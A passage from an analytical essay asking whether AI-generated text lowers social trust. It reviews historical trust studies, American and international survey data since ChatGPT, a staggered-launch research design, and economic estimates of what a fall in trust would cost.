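Even if a study found that robocalls didn't reduce trust, synthetic text still might. People usually recognize a robocall within seconds, so they can blame a machine or a company. A generated reply about a flat seems to come from a particular person, so if it turns out to be false, the reader may blame that person or people like them.

### Doubts about the long-run studies

The slave trade and influenza studies provide the most striking evidence that damage to trust can last, but they are also the easiest to doubt. One problem is spatial correlation, the tendency of nearby places to be alike. Neighbouring peoples often share a climate, a religion and a history. If trust and slave exports both vary gradually from place to place, they can appear related even if neither affected the other.

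The number of survey respondents can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nunn and Wantchekon had about 20,000 respondents but only 185 ethnic groups, and each group has a single figure for slave exports. Their estimate for trust in neighbours is 4.7 times its standard error. If neighbouring groups are so similar that all 185 provide only as much information as 20 independent groups, the standard error would be about three times as large (√(185/20)). The estimate would then be only about 1.5 times its standard error and no longer statistically significant.

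Nunn and Wantchekon tested for this problem by recalculating the standard errors to allow for similarity between places less than five degrees (roughly 550 kilometres) apart, and got almost the same result. That is reassuring about local similarity, but the correction ignores similarity over greater distances, such as along the West African coast. A further check would be to replace the slave export figures with random numbers that vary as smoothly across the map, and see how often they seem to predict trust just as well.

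The influenza study is more vulnerable to this problem than the Stasi study, because it relies on death rates in just 18 countries, while the Stasi study compares adjacent counties.

Colonial rule, independence and other events between the slave trades and 2005 could also have affected trust. Nunn and Wantchekon control for several measures of colonial influence, and estimate that unmeasured factors would have to matter 3 to 11 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. They can't tell exactly how the distrust lasted. Weak institutions and low trust may have kept reinforcing each other. Alternatively, traders may have captured more of the trusting people than the wary ones. In that case, average trust would have fallen without anybody learning to distrust, and we could learn nothing from the slave trades about how people respond to deception.

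Researchers are also more likely to look for lasting effects of famous disasters than of forgotten ones, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find them. These cases show that damage to trust can last, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

### What made the damage last

Betrayal by people one knows is the most obvious feature of the slave trades and the Stasi, but lasting damage to trust doesn't seem to require it. Neither influenza nor the fall in oil prices that hurt Russia involved such betrayal. Synthetic text mostly passes between people who don't know each other well. Even between friends, a generated apology may disappoint the recipient, but it is a much smaller betrayal than a report to the secret police.

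In most of the cases where trust stayed low for years, people risked losing their freedom, their lives, their jobs or their savings. Television is the main exception, because it seems to have lowered trust with little at stake for the viewer. A reader who discovers that a chatbot wrote a LinkedIn post has lost almost nothing, but the flat hunter can lose a month's rent, so fraud is again the most likely way for synthetic text to do lasting harm.

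It also matters whether people can avoid the source of the threat. East Germans couldn't stop dealing with colleagues and neighbours, any of whom might be informers. People frightened by Madoff's fraud could move their money to a bank, and people who dislike robocalls can leave the phone unanswered. Readers who distrust unsolicited messages can usually ignore them or ask to meet the sender. They will find this harder if landlords and employers deal with strangers only in writing.

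Television and broadband differ from the other shocks because people kept using them, and synthetic text is likely to stay in use too. The main uncertainty with a lasting change like this is whether people adapt, as they did to spam and as Italian voters and politicians seem to have done to broadband.

For damage to outlive the people who suffered it, parents must pass it on to their children, or institutions must keep it going. Suppose each generation passes on a share *p* of its loss of trust. After *n* generations,

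remaining loss = original loss × *p*ⁿ.

The slave trades' effect on trust in neighbours was about 0.16 standard deviations in 2005, roughly a century, or four generations, after the trades ended. If *p* is the share of their distrust that parents pass on to their children, only 6% of the original loss of trust remains after four generations when *p* is 0.5, and 41% remains when it is 0.8. The original effect would therefore have been about 2.6 standard deviations with *p* at 0.5, which is implausibly large, and about 0.4 with *p* at 0.8. So the finding is credible only if families pass on most of their distrust or something else, such as weak institutions, sustains it.

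Such strong transmission is hard to reconcile with the Australian twin study, in which fraternal twins who had grown up together were barely more alike in their trust than unrelated people. But a norm shared by a whole community could last for generations without making siblings much more like each other than like their neighbours, so twin studies may not detect it.

Parents warn their children about strangers on the internet, and synthetic text gives them another reason to. A child can follow a specific warning, such as "don't send money to someone you've only met online," without learning that most people are dishonest, but a child who grows up hearing that nobody means what they write may draw that broader conclusion. No survey can yet show which lesson children are learning, because those who learned to read after ChatGPT appeared are too young for surveys of adults.

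## What trust surveys have recorded since chatbots spread

Surveys show no overall fall in generalized trust since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the United States, trust dipped until 2025 and then mostly recovered. Between 2020 and 2025 it rose in Germany and Sweden but fell in France, and more recent polls found declines in Ireland and Australia. These results don't settle whether synthetic text affects trust, because other changes could have raised trust while AI lowered it.

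### A decline that began in the 1960s

Americans were losing trust in each other long before chatbots spread. The share of General Social Survey respondents who trusted others fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, continuing a decline that began in the mid-1960s, according to *Trust* (Kenworthy, 2025).

Much of the later fall in trust seems to come from cohort replacement. Pew Research Center finds that each recent generation is less trusting than the one before, so average trust drops as younger adults replace older people who die. Suppose 1% of adults die each year, and the young adults who replace them are 40 percentage points less likely to trust most people. Average trust then falls by 0.4 points a year, or 4 points a decade, even if nobody changes their mind.

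Trust within each generation has been steadier. *Gen Z Doesn't Trust Anyone*, an analysis of the same survey, found that trust fell by ten points over about five decades among the Silent Generation, the one before the baby boomers. Trust held steady among boomers from 1972 to 2010 and, if anything, rose slightly in Generation X. Boomers' trust dropped in the last few years of data, but the survey also moved partly online in those years.

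Cohort replacement explains how the average fell, but not why each generation started out less trusting. Kenworthy checks the usual explanations against the timing. Violent crime rose as trust fell in the 1960s and 1970s, but trust didn't recover when crime dropped after the early 1990s. Income inequality started rising only after trust had begun to fall. Declining trust in government and shrinking membership of civic groups fit the dates better. Some of the causes, whatever they were, may still be lowering trust, so it could fall further in the 2020s even if chatbots had no effect.

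### Six years of one American poll

The most useful recent record comes from the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), which has put the same question to between 3,400 and 6,500 American adults every year since 2021. It offers "most people can't be trusted" as the alternative, so its figures run higher than those of the General Social Survey. These are the percentages who said most people can be trusted:

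| Born | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 72 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 74 | 77 |
| 1960s | 60 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 58 | 63 |
| 1970s | 59 | 53 | 54 | 49 | 51 | 55 |
| 1980s | 46 | 43 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 45 |
| 1990s | 40 | 39 | 36 | 38 | 41 | 43 |
| 2000s | 23 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 30 | 35 |
| All adults | 55 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 54 |

Trust fell 4 points between 2022 and 2025, and sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points between those years. Trust then rose 3 points by 2026, while AI text was spreading across the web faster than before, which makes the earlier fall harder to attribute to chatbots. Over the whole period, trust fell 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.6.

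Between 2021 and 2026, people born before 1960 went from roughly 27% of American adults to 21%, while those born in the 2000s went from about 7% to 14%. If every cohort had kept its 2021 level of trust, this shift would have lowered average trust by about 3 points. The average fell by only 1 point because trust rose within four of the six cohorts.

The youngest cohort gained the most, rising from 23% to 35%. With roughly 200 such respondents in 2021 and 600 in 2026, a change of more than about 9 points is unlikely to be chance, so the rise is probably real. But the two polls compare partly different people, because the cohort's adults were 18 to 21 in 2021 and more than half of its adults in 2026 had been too young for the earlier poll. Some of the rise could also come from age, if people become more trusting as they settle into adult life. Either way, someone who thought chatbots were eroding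 trust would not expect the largest gain among people who came of age alongside them.

The poll also shows that comparing heavy and light users of a technology can easily mislead. Among adults who had used at most one social media platform in the past week, 59% trusted most people, compared with 46% of those who had used five or more. But the young are less trusting anyway, and they use more platforms: 32% of the youngest cohort used five or more, compared with 6% of the oldest. Within cohorts, the pattern mostly disappears. Among people born in the 1970s, for instance, 62% of the lightest users and 63% of the heaviest trusted most people, as did 46% of those who used four platforms.

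Those subgroups are small, and the number of platforms someone uses is a poor measure of how long they spend there or what they read. The result suggests that social media isn't the main reason young Americans are less trusting than old ones, though it doesn't rule out the harm that Sabatini and Sarracino found in Italy.

### Callers, callers-in and strangers online

In the June 2026 poll, 1,514 adults rated how much they trusted particular kinds of people. Of these adults, 34% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in a stranger who strikes up a conversation, 11% in an unknown person who knocks on the door in the afternoon, and 6% in an unknown person who phones to sell something. The figure for casual acquaintances was 64%.

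Americans distrust sales calls almost completely, yet about half of them still trust most people. Distrust of one channel can evidently become extreme without general trust collapsing, although nobody knows whether general trust would be higher if telemarketing had never existed. The oldest and youngest cohorts also differ in whom they trust. Only 2% of people born before 1960 trust a sales caller, compared with 12% of those born in the 2000s, but 40% of the older group trust a stranger who starts a conversation, compared with 24% of the younger group.

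The list left out people known only from messages, like the stranger the flat hunter deals with. The General Social Survey included them in 2024. According to the documentation page *intrust*, respondents were asked to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trust people they communicate with on the internet but have never met in person. The question belongs to a new set on digital life that survey teams in other countries are also using, according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025). There is no figure from before ChatGPT for comparison, but a later round could show whether trust in online strangers is falling faster than trust in most people.

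In the Marquette poll, 82% of respondents said Americans' trust in one another was shrinking, and 5% said it was growing. Trust has fallen over the past half-century, but it is not clear that it has fallen in the past five years. People born in the 2000s were just as likely to say trust was shrinking, though trust in their own cohort had risen by half. A survey in which most people said AI was destroying trust would be similarly weak evidence that it was.

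### Other American surveys

Trust looks level between 2022 and 2024 in the General Social Survey. The documentation page *trustnv* lists NORC's raw counts for the version of the trust question that doesn't display "it depends" as an option. In 2022, 197 people chose the trusting answer and 391 chose the careful one, and in 2024, 217 and 413 did. The trusting share was about 34% both times. These counts are unweighted and cover only part of the sample, and with around 600 answers a year, they can't rule out a change of 5 points in either direction.

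Other accounts of the same survey give much lower figures. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust* puts the trusting share at 24.8% in 2024, which would mean a steep fall since 2018. The most likely explanation is that this figure includes web respondents who were offered "it depends", an option that had roughly halved the trusting share in earlier rounds. The interviews ended in December 2024, so the survey does not yet cover the two years in which AI text spread fastest.

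Pew Research Center found little change with other wordings. Asked to choose between saying that most people can be trusted and that most people can't, 52% chose the trusting answer in 2018 and 55% in February 2025. On a four-point scale, about six in ten said in both years that they could trust most people a great deal or a fair amount. Among panel members questioned in both 2020 and 2025, 14% had gained trust and 11% had lost it. Those who didn't live comfortably were more likely to have lost trust, which resembles what happened in Russia's recession.

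The AmericasBarometer, a survey of countries across the Americas, includes a question about how trustworthy "people from around where you live" are. *Social trust in Canada and the USA* (Neuman, 2026) reports that 19% of Americans called such people untrustworthy or not very trustworthy in 2021, 2023 and 2025. In Canada the share was 17% in 2023 and 2025, up from an average of 14% in the 2010s. But people can judge their neighbours by meeting them, so answers to this question would probably be among the last to show any harm from synthetic text.

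According to Scribner (2026), in *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*, the share of Americans who told the pollster Gallup that they trust the American people's judgment in a democracy fell from 54% in 2024 to 53% and then 51% in 2026. This is a view about how others vote, and someone who distrusts voters' judgment can still expect a stranger to return a deposit.

### Other countries

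Among countries that have chatbots, trust has risen in some and fallen in others. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025 and found that the share of respondents who said most people can be trusted ranged from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden. Since 2020, trust had risen by 13 percentage points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, and fallen by 6 in France. In Indonesia it rose from 41% to 53% in a single year, so fast that a difference between the two samples may explain some of the increase.

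The 2020 interviews took place early in the pandemic, which could have made that year an unusual baseline, and ChatGPT came out about halfway through the next five years. So these changes don't show whether AI raised or lowered trust.

Trust was already rising in several rich countries. Pew Research Center reports that trust as measured by the World Values Survey rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The European Social Survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, also shows trust rising in many European countries. Most of that period came before chatbots, but the trend provides a baseline for judging later results. If trust in a country had been rising by half a point a year, five years without change would leave it 2.5 points below its earlier trend.

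Surveys in Ireland and Australia give the clearest evidence that trust has fallen. The Meath Chronicle's *Level of trust in most people down, figures show* (2026) cites figures from Ireland's statistics office showing that the share of people who trust most others fell from 82.5% in 2023 to 78.7% in 2025. The office counts anyone who answers 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale as trusting, so a person who moves from 6 to 5 drops out of the total. The Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) reports that a June 2026 poll of more than 3,500 Australians found trust between people at its lowest level this decade. However, *Mapping Social Cohesion 2026* (O'Donnell, Falkiner and Prentice, 2026) reports that a broader index of Australian social cohesion has scored 78 every year since 2023.

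People may also be retreating towards those they know. The communications consultancy Edelman found in its 2026 survey that seven in ten respondents worldwide were unwilling or hesitant to trust people with different values or sources of information, while trust in neighbours and colleagues had risen. Edelman considers economic insecurity a key cause, according to Communicate magazine's *Public trust declines as economic anxiety deepens, survey finds*. Synthetic text could prompt the same retreat, but these figures can't separate the two causes.

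### What a level average can hide

Surveys record only the sum of everything that affects trust:

observed change = effect of AI + effect of everything else.

Trust in the Marquette poll fell 1 point from 2021 to 2026. Cohort replacement accounts for a drop of about 3 points, so AI and all other influences together must have added about 2. AI may have had no effect while recovery from the pandemic added 2 points, or AI may have lowered trust by 2 points while the recovery added 4. The averages fit both explanations equally well.

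The surveys make a very large effect of AI on trust less plausible, but they are easily compatible with an effect of 2 or 3 points. If AI had lowered trust by 10 points, something else would have had to raise it by 12 in the same five years, and nobody has identified what that could be.

An effect could also appear later. If people form their trust while growing up, as Uslaner believes, surveys of adults will show the effect only as today's teenagers turn 18. About 1.6% of American adults turned 18 in the past year. Even if each new group of 18-year-olds were 10 points less trusting than it would have been without AI, the average would fall by 0.16 points a year. After five years the loss would be 0.8 points, which would be hard to detect even with the Marquette poll.

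Low awareness may also be limiting the effect. In experiments, most readers assumed a person had written the text unless told otherwise. Americans also don't report growing confusion about information in general. In an AP-NORC poll (2026), 37% said it was easy to know whether information is true, little changed since 2024. If awareness rose sharply, for instance after a wave of fraud, the steady averages of the past few years would be a poor guide to what followed.

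If trust starts to fall while the amount of AI text rises, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, of the trends Kenworthy compares with American trust, the foreign-born share of the population has the strongest correlation, at −0.93. But he doesn't accept immigration as the explanation, because trust fell fastest in the 1960s and 1970s, when the foreign-born share was still quite low.

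Almost everyone online is exposed to synthetic text, so researchers can't easily isolate its effect in the usual way, by comparing people who were exposed with people who weren't. People who never use a chatbot still read posts and emails from people who do, and those who avoid the internet altogether differ from everyone else in age, income and many other ways.

### A design that could isolate the effect

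What researchers can still find is variation in timing. Companies often launch a feature in some places or languages before others, and a staggered launch creates a temporary comparison group. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect = change in trust where the tool has arrived − change in trust where it hasn't yet.

A rental site might add a tool that writes landlords' replies, in Danish this year and in Finnish next year. If trust this year falls by 2 points among Danish users and rises by 1 point among Finnish users, the tool's estimated effect is −2 − 1 = −3 points. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a Europe-wide recession, cancels out.

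A scandal in Denmark would affect trust there but not in the comparison group, so one pair of languages isn't enough. The researchers would want a dozen or more launches at different times, preferably in random order. They would also want several surveys before each launch to check that trust had been moving in parallel across the groups, because if trust in Denmark was already falling before the tool arrived, the tool didn't start the decline.

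An experiment would have to assign the tool to whole cities or languages rather than to individual users. If half the landlords in Copenhagen had it, every tenant there, including those in the "no AI" group, would read some replies written with it and some without.

Meanwhile, Finnish landlords could use an ordinary chatbot, so researchers would be comparing more synthetic text with less. They can correct for that by measuring how much the tool changed the synthetic share of replies. Suppose it raised that share from 20% to 50% and lowered trust by 0.6 points. If the effect is proportional, going from no synthetic replies to all synthetic replies would lower trust by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 points.

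The practical obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect when trust is near 50%, researchers would need about 29,000 people in each of four surveys, one before and one after in each place, assuming a design effect of 1.5. If they questioned the same people twice, they would need about 15,000 in each place, assuming a quarter of them changed their answers, as in Pew's panel. Rental sites and social networks have that many users, but few pollsters could afford a survey that large.

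Researchers have used launch dates this way to study narrower questions. Cui and colleagues studied hiring around the arrival of Freelancer.com's proposal tool, and Lerman and colleagues studied reviews in the weeks after OpenAI released new models. Neither team asked people whether most people can be trusted. A platform could add that question to the user surveys it sends before and after its next launch.

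## What lower trust would cost an economy

The surveys can't rule out that AI has lowered generalized trust by 2 or 3 percentage points. By the best-known estimates, a lasting 3-point fall would slow a country's economic growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Later research suggests the effect is half that or less, and possibly zero. The cost also depends on whether strangers have become less honest, because trusting dishonest people also loses money.

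### How distrust becomes expensive

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust". Someone has to pay, deliver or start work first, and if nobody dares to, the deal doesn't happen. If a flat hunter won't risk a deposit with an honest owner, for example, the hunter goes without a flat and the owner loses a month's rent.

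People can also go ahead with the deal and spend time protecting themselves. Zak and Knack (2001), in *Trust and Growth*, built a model of this in which people hand their savings to brokers, who know the true return and can lie about it. Savers can investigate their broker, but each hour of investigation costs them an hour's pay. They therefore keep checking until

an hour's wage = money saved by one more hour of checking.

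Suppose a saver earns $30 an hour, and the first hour of checking a broker prevents $100 in losses, the second $50 and the third $20. The saver checks for two hours and gives up $60 in wages. If the broker were honest and the saver had good reason to believe it, the saver would have spent those two hours working, and the economy would have produced more. People also save less when they expect brokers to take part of the return. In the model, if trust is low enough, people save too little for the economy to grow.

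Entrepreneurs who have to watch their partners, employees and suppliers have less time to develop new products. Owners who distrust their managers make more decisions themselves, which limits how large the firm can grow. Voters who expect businesses to cheat may ask for more regulation, which honest businesses must also pay to follow.

*The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) lists earlier studies that support several of these channels. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales linked trust to patterns of trade between countries and to the size of a country's stock market. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that firms are more decentralized where trust is higher. Philippe Aghion and colleagues linked low trust to heavier regulation. But the causation could run in both directions. Heavy regulation, for instance, gives officials more chances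 to demand bribes, which could lower trust.

Zak and Knack compared 41 countries and found that each additional percentage point of trust was associated with investment higher by 0.133% of GDP. At that rate, a country with 3 points less trust would invest about 0.4% of GDP less, compared with average investment of 21.8%.

### Trust and growth across countries

People in rich countries tend to trust each other more. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, the median share who said most people can be trusted was 59% across 16 high-income countries and 27% across nine middle-income ones. But the United States had the highest income per person of the countries surveyed, and Americans were only about as trusting as Indonesians and Spaniards.

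This pattern can't show whether trust makes countries rich or wealth makes people trusting, so economists have asked whether trusting countries grow faster than others that start from a similar position. Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies using the World Values Survey. Between 1980 and 1992, income per person grew 0.082 percentage points a year faster for each extra percentage point of trust. Membership of clubs and other formal groups, which Robert Putnam had emphasized, was not associated with better economic performance.

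Zak and Knack added 12 countries, most of them poorer, and studied growth from 1970 to 1992. Trust in their sample ranged from 5.5% in Peru to 61.2% in Norway. After controlling for each country's initincome, schooling and the price of investment goods, they found a coefficient on trust of 0.063. It fell to 0.045 when they also held investment constant, so measured investment seems to account for a little under a third of the link between trust and growth.

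Both studies compare countries that also differ in their laws, geography and history. To avoid this problem, Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, studied how trust changed within countries over most of the twentieth century. No surveys go back that far, so they inferred past trust from the answers of immigrants' descendants in the United States, as the influenza study later did.

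Algan and Cahuc compared 24 countries in 1935 and 2000. They found that changes in inherited trust explained a substantial part of the changes in income per person, even after they allowed for each country's permanent characteristics. Differences in inherited trust accounted for most of the income gap between Sweden and other developed countries. In developing countries, past development and permanent characteristics mattered more.

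The weak point is the sample size for each country. *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2012), a published comment with the same title as Algan and Cahuc's paper, accepts that the data show a strong link but objects that most of the estimates for 1935 rest on tiny samples. Algan and Cahuc included countries with as few as 16 respondents. If 40% of 16 people are trusting, the margin of error is about plus or minus 24 percentage points. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they don't readily explain the strong one Algan and Cahuc found, but they do make the result fragile.

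Another problem is that people partly choose their ancestry, as *Migration and the epidemiological approach* (Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues, 2024) points out. Respondents to the American survey can name up to three countries, and Algan and Cahuc used the one each respondent felt closest to. If trusting Americans of mixed descent prefer to call themselves Swedish, Sweden will seem to have passed on more trust than it did.

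### What a 3-point fall would cost

Suppose trust in a country falls by 3 percentage points and stays there. With Zak and Knack's coefficient,

fall in annual growth = 3 × 0.063 ≈ 0.19 percentage points.

An economy that would have grown by 2% a year grows by about 1.8% instead. After ten years it is about 1.8% smaller than it would have been, so someone who would have earned $60,000 a year earns roughly $1,100 less.

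Even if nothing is wrong with the study, that figure is imprecise because it is based on only 41 countries. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in growth runs from about 0.07 to 0.31 points.

#### Reverse causation

Zak and Knack measured trust in 1981 or later, but their growth figures start in 1970, so growth may have raised trust. They reply that countries' trust levels in 1981 and 1990–91 had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that trust changes slowly enough for a later survey to stand in for an earlier one. Roth points out in *Trust and Growth* (2024) that this correlation would stay high even if trust fell everywhere at once. In his data, trust in some countries changed a great deal over longer periods, falling from 50% to 10% in Greece between 1985 and 2015 and rising from 52% to 74% in Denmark between 1980 and 2015.

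Zak and Knack also used the Catholic, Muslim and Orthodox shares of the population as instruments for trust. The coefficient barely changed, at 0.060, which implies that a 3-point fall in trust would lower growth by 0.18 points. But religion could affect growth in other ways, such as through education or law. Algan and Cahuc object that an instrument that doesn't change over time can't separate the effect of trust from that of a country's other permanent features.

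Income clearly can affect trust. In Russia's 2009 recession, a 10% fall in a region's income lowered trust by 5 points, so a 6% fall would be enough to cause the whole 3-point drop. An analysis published by the World Economic Forum (2015) studies whether prosperity increases trust by using oil prices, which change oil exporters' incomes for reasons unrelated to how much people there trust each other.

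Nobody knows how much of the 0.063 is due to reverse causation. If a third of it were, the cost of the 3-point fall would drop from 0.19 to 0.13 points. The bias could also run the other way, since rapid growth can break up communities and reduce trust. In that case, the comparison between countries would understate the benefits of trust.

#### Few countries and selective publication

When a study covers only a few dozen countries, a few of them can determine the result. Knack and Keefer's estimate was sensitive to whether they included South Korea and Brazil. In 2004, Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and colleagues tested both early studies and found Zak and Knack's results moderately to highly robust, but Knack and Keefer's robust only in a limited sense.

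In 2008, Niclas Berggren and colleagues repeated the analysis using growth in 63 countries during the 1990s. According to Roth's summary, once they removed outliers such as China, trust was statistically significant in only 10% of their 1,140 regressions. The average coefficient was half as large as earlier studies had reported. Halving Zak and Knack's figure reduces the estimated loss of growth from the 3-point fall to about 0.09 points.

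Researchers may also leave weak results unpublished. *Social Capital and Economic Growth* (Xue, Reed and van Aert, 2023) examines 993 estimates from 81 studies for signs of this. Social capital includes trust, but also things like club membership and voting. To make the results comparable, the paper converts each one into roughly a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after allowing for other factors.

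The average was 0.16, and less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as they would if researchers or journals had discarded small, imprecise results. After correcting for this pattern, Xue and colleagues put the average between 0.05 and 0.08, below the 0.10 that economists who study growth might call small. They found no sign that trust matters more than other kinds of social capital.

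I converted Zak and Knack's result with the same formula and got a partial correlation of about 0.46. If the true value in their data were 0.05 to 0.08, the coefficient would shrink to a sixth of its size or less, and the 3-point fall in trust would slow growth by only 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points.

This translation is rough because the average combines trust with other kinds of social capital, and results for countries with results for cities and regions. The correction also depends on the method. An earlier version of the analysis, which measured effects slightly differently, found larger effects and weaker evidence of selective publication.

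#### Differences between countries and changes within one

Norway is more trusting than Peru and grew faster, but that doesn't show what would happen if Norwegians became less trusting. Roth's study comes closer because it follows 75 countries over five-year periods from 1980 to 2019 and controls for each country's permanent characteristics.

When Roth fitted a straight line, the link between trust and growth was weak and not statistically significant. A curve fitted better:

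contribution of trust to annual growth = 0.119 × trust − 0.00134 × trust².

Growth is highest when 44.4% of people are trusting, and more trust than that goes with slower growth. The effect of a 3-point fall in trust therefore depends on the starting level. A fall from 20% to 17% would lower annual growth by 0.21 percentage points. A fall from 34%, roughly the American level on the standard trust question, to 31% would lower it by 0.10 points, and a fall from 60% to 57% would raise it by 0.11 points.

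Roth also reports a version that uses only changes within countries. Its curve peaks at 33.3%, so the same fall from 34% lowers growth by less than 0.01 points. Roth prefers the other version because this one can be biased when a country's past income helps to predict its growth. Neither curve is very reliable, because Roth had to fill gaps in the trust data by interpolation. The preferred curve also lost statistical significance when Roth controlled for openness to trade or included all 110 available countries.

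These are the estimates for a country that starts at 34% and would otherwise grow by 2% a year:

| Basis of the estimate | Reduction in annual growth | Reduction in the size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Knack and Keefer | 0.25 points | 2.4% |
| Zak and Knack | 0.19 points | 1.8% |
| Half of Zak and Knack's coefficient, as Berggren and colleagues' results suggest | 0.09 points | 0.9% |
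| Roth, preferred curve | 0.10 points | 0.9% |
| Roth, changes within countries only | under 0.01 points | under 0.1% |
| Zak and Knack's data with the correlation from Xue and colleagues | 0.02–0.03 points | 0.2–0.3% |

The estimates in the lower half of the table deserve more weight because they draw on more countries or more studies. Even these may be too high for the United States, where Xue and colleagues found substantially smaller effects than elsewhere. They suggest that American institutions may partly substitute for social capital.

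A change in trust may also be a poor guide to growth over a few years. Trust in Germany rose by 13 points between 2020 and 2025, which by Zak and Knack's coefficient should have added 0.8 points to annual growth, but the economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024. Energy prices and weak exports were major causes, so the contraction doesn't refute a link between trust and growth, but other influences can easily outweigh an effect of this size.

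### The right amount of trust

Roth's curve suggests that a country can have too much trust for its own economic good, and there is better evidence that a person can. Butler and colleagues compared the incomes of about 102,000 people in the European Social Survey with their answers on its 0-to-10 trust scale. Income was highest among people who answered around 7. Those who answered 0 earned 14% less, a gap about as large as the benefit of a college degree, and those who answered 10 earned 7.3% less.

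Butler and colleagues' explanation is that wary people turn down good deals, while very trusting people get cheated. In their model, an investor decides how much to invest in the venture of a stranger who may steal the money. The investor earns the most by correctly estimating the share of strangers who are honest.

Suppose the investor has 100 units of money and 60% of strangers are honest. With one simple choice of returns, the model gives

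average income = 136 − 100 × (believed share − 0.6)².

An investor who correctly believes that 60% are honest earns 136. One who believes that 30% or 90% are honest earns 127. Small mistakes cost the investor very little; one who believes that 50% are honest still earns 135.

Honest strangers lose more from that mistake than the investor does. The investor now puts in 25 units instead of 36, and if the two sides split the proceeds equally, an honest partner earns 100 instead of 120. Distrust can therefore cost an economy much more than it costs distrustful people, and most of the loss would not show up in a survey of their incomes.

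Higher income might also make people more trusting, since the rich can better afford to be cheated. That could explain why income rises with trust up to 7, but not why it falls after that. Butler and colleagues also used the fact that families tend to pass on trust to estimate its effect on income. They found that trusting people were more likely to have been cheated by banks, food sellers, repairmen or people selling second-hand goods.

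Most people seem to trust strangers less than would maximize their income. In a country where the average answer is 5, Butler and colleagues estimate that an answer of 6.7 would bring the highest income. A general fall in trust would therefore move the typical person further below the best level, unless strangers had also become less reliable.

### When more caution is a gain

The flat hunter's best response depends on how many advertisers are honest. Suppose a good flat is worth €300 to the flat hunter after all costs, and a swindler would take a deposit of €700. If *p* is the share of honest advertisers, paying without any checks brings an average gain of

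300 × *p* − 700 × (1 − *p*).

This is positive only if *p* is above 70%. When 75% of the advertisers who write well are honest, a flat hunter gains €50 on average by paying. If chatbots let every swindler write well and the share drops to 60%, a flat hunter who pays loses €100 on average. One who becomes more cautious and stops paying is therefore €100 better off, on average, than one who doesn't notice the change and keeps paying.

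If the share is still 75% but the flat hunter believes it has dropped to 60%, the same caution costs the flat hunter €50 each time, and an honest owner loses a tenant. A survey would show the same fall in trust in both cases.

When messages really have become less reliable, caution can't restore what people used to gain by trusting them. The cautious flat hunter avoids losing €100 but no longer gains the €50 that was available before. That loss comes from fraud and from writing from which readers can learn less about the writer, so restoring people's trust alone would increase it.

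### Checking messages without distrusting people

The flat hunter could also check before paying. Suppose two hours of phone calls and a visit to the land registry cost €40 in time and reliably expose a swindler. When 60% of advertisers are honest, checking brings an average gain of 0.6 × 300 − 40 = €140, which is much better than walking away. Checking is worth the trouble as soon as the expected loss to swindlers exceeds its cost:

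700 × (1 − *p*) > 40,

or once more than about 6% of advertisers are dishonest.

The flat hunter can do all this and still believe that most people are decent. A few swindlers with chatbots can send a large share of the messages, so messages can become less reliable without people becoming less honest. Similarly, an accountant who phones a supplier to confirm an emailed change of bank details may trust the supplier completely but doubt whether the supplier sent the email.

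*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) hides this difference by defining trust as reduced monitoring, so that anyone who checks more trusts less by definition. This definition works well for long relationships in which each side knows who the other is, but less well for email, where people may check only to find out who they are dealing with.

The cost of extra checks could rival the cost of lower trust. If everyone spent two more minutes of an eight-hour working day confirming that messages were genuine, the checks would take up 0.4% of working time. Most of the lower estimates of the loss from a 3-point fall in trust range from 0.2% to 0.9% of the economy after ten years. Two minutes is only an illustration, and better verification systems could reduce the time needed. But the cost of checking would begin at once, and survey questions about whether most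 people can be trusted would not measure it.

An economy would also lose if people kept trusting strangers without checking them, but chose less well among them. Most of the simulated 1% loss on Freelancer.com came from worse choices by employers, who could no longer learn much from proposals.

In Perret and colleagues' model, trust lets people who deal with each other repeatedly check on each other less often. Trusting players check a partner every time at first, then only occasionally once the partner has proved cooperative. Over 20 deals, a player who checks the first five and one in five of the rest makes 8 checks on average instead of 20. Perret and colleagues also warn that language models may make checking harder, because a buyer who wants to know whether a seller is reliable has to work out which reviews are genuine.

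In the model, occasional checks also help when players sometimes make mistakes. Two players who check every move and retaliate stop cooperating after one accidental slip, while a player who checks less often may never notice it. Similarly, a landlord who runs every message from a long-standing tenant through an AI detector could damage a good relationship over a false alarm or a polite note that a chatbot wrote.

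## What can replace trust in plain text

Employers who learn little from cover letters can turn to recommendations, work histories and in-person meetings. People looking for a flat have similar options, along with identity checks and labels on AI text. Most of these help strangers deal with each other more safely, but they tend to shut out honest people who are new, poor or badly connected. Their effect on generalized trust is less clear. In experiments, reputation systems seem to have helped people learn to trust strangers, while binding contracts hindered that learning.

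### Recommendations and meetings

A good cover letter used to show that a candidate was capable and wanted that particular job, as the economist Judd Kessler explains in a column for Knowledge at Wharton. A supervisor's recommendation can replace the evidence of ability. It matters little if a chatbot wrote every word, as long as the supervisor stands by the contents.

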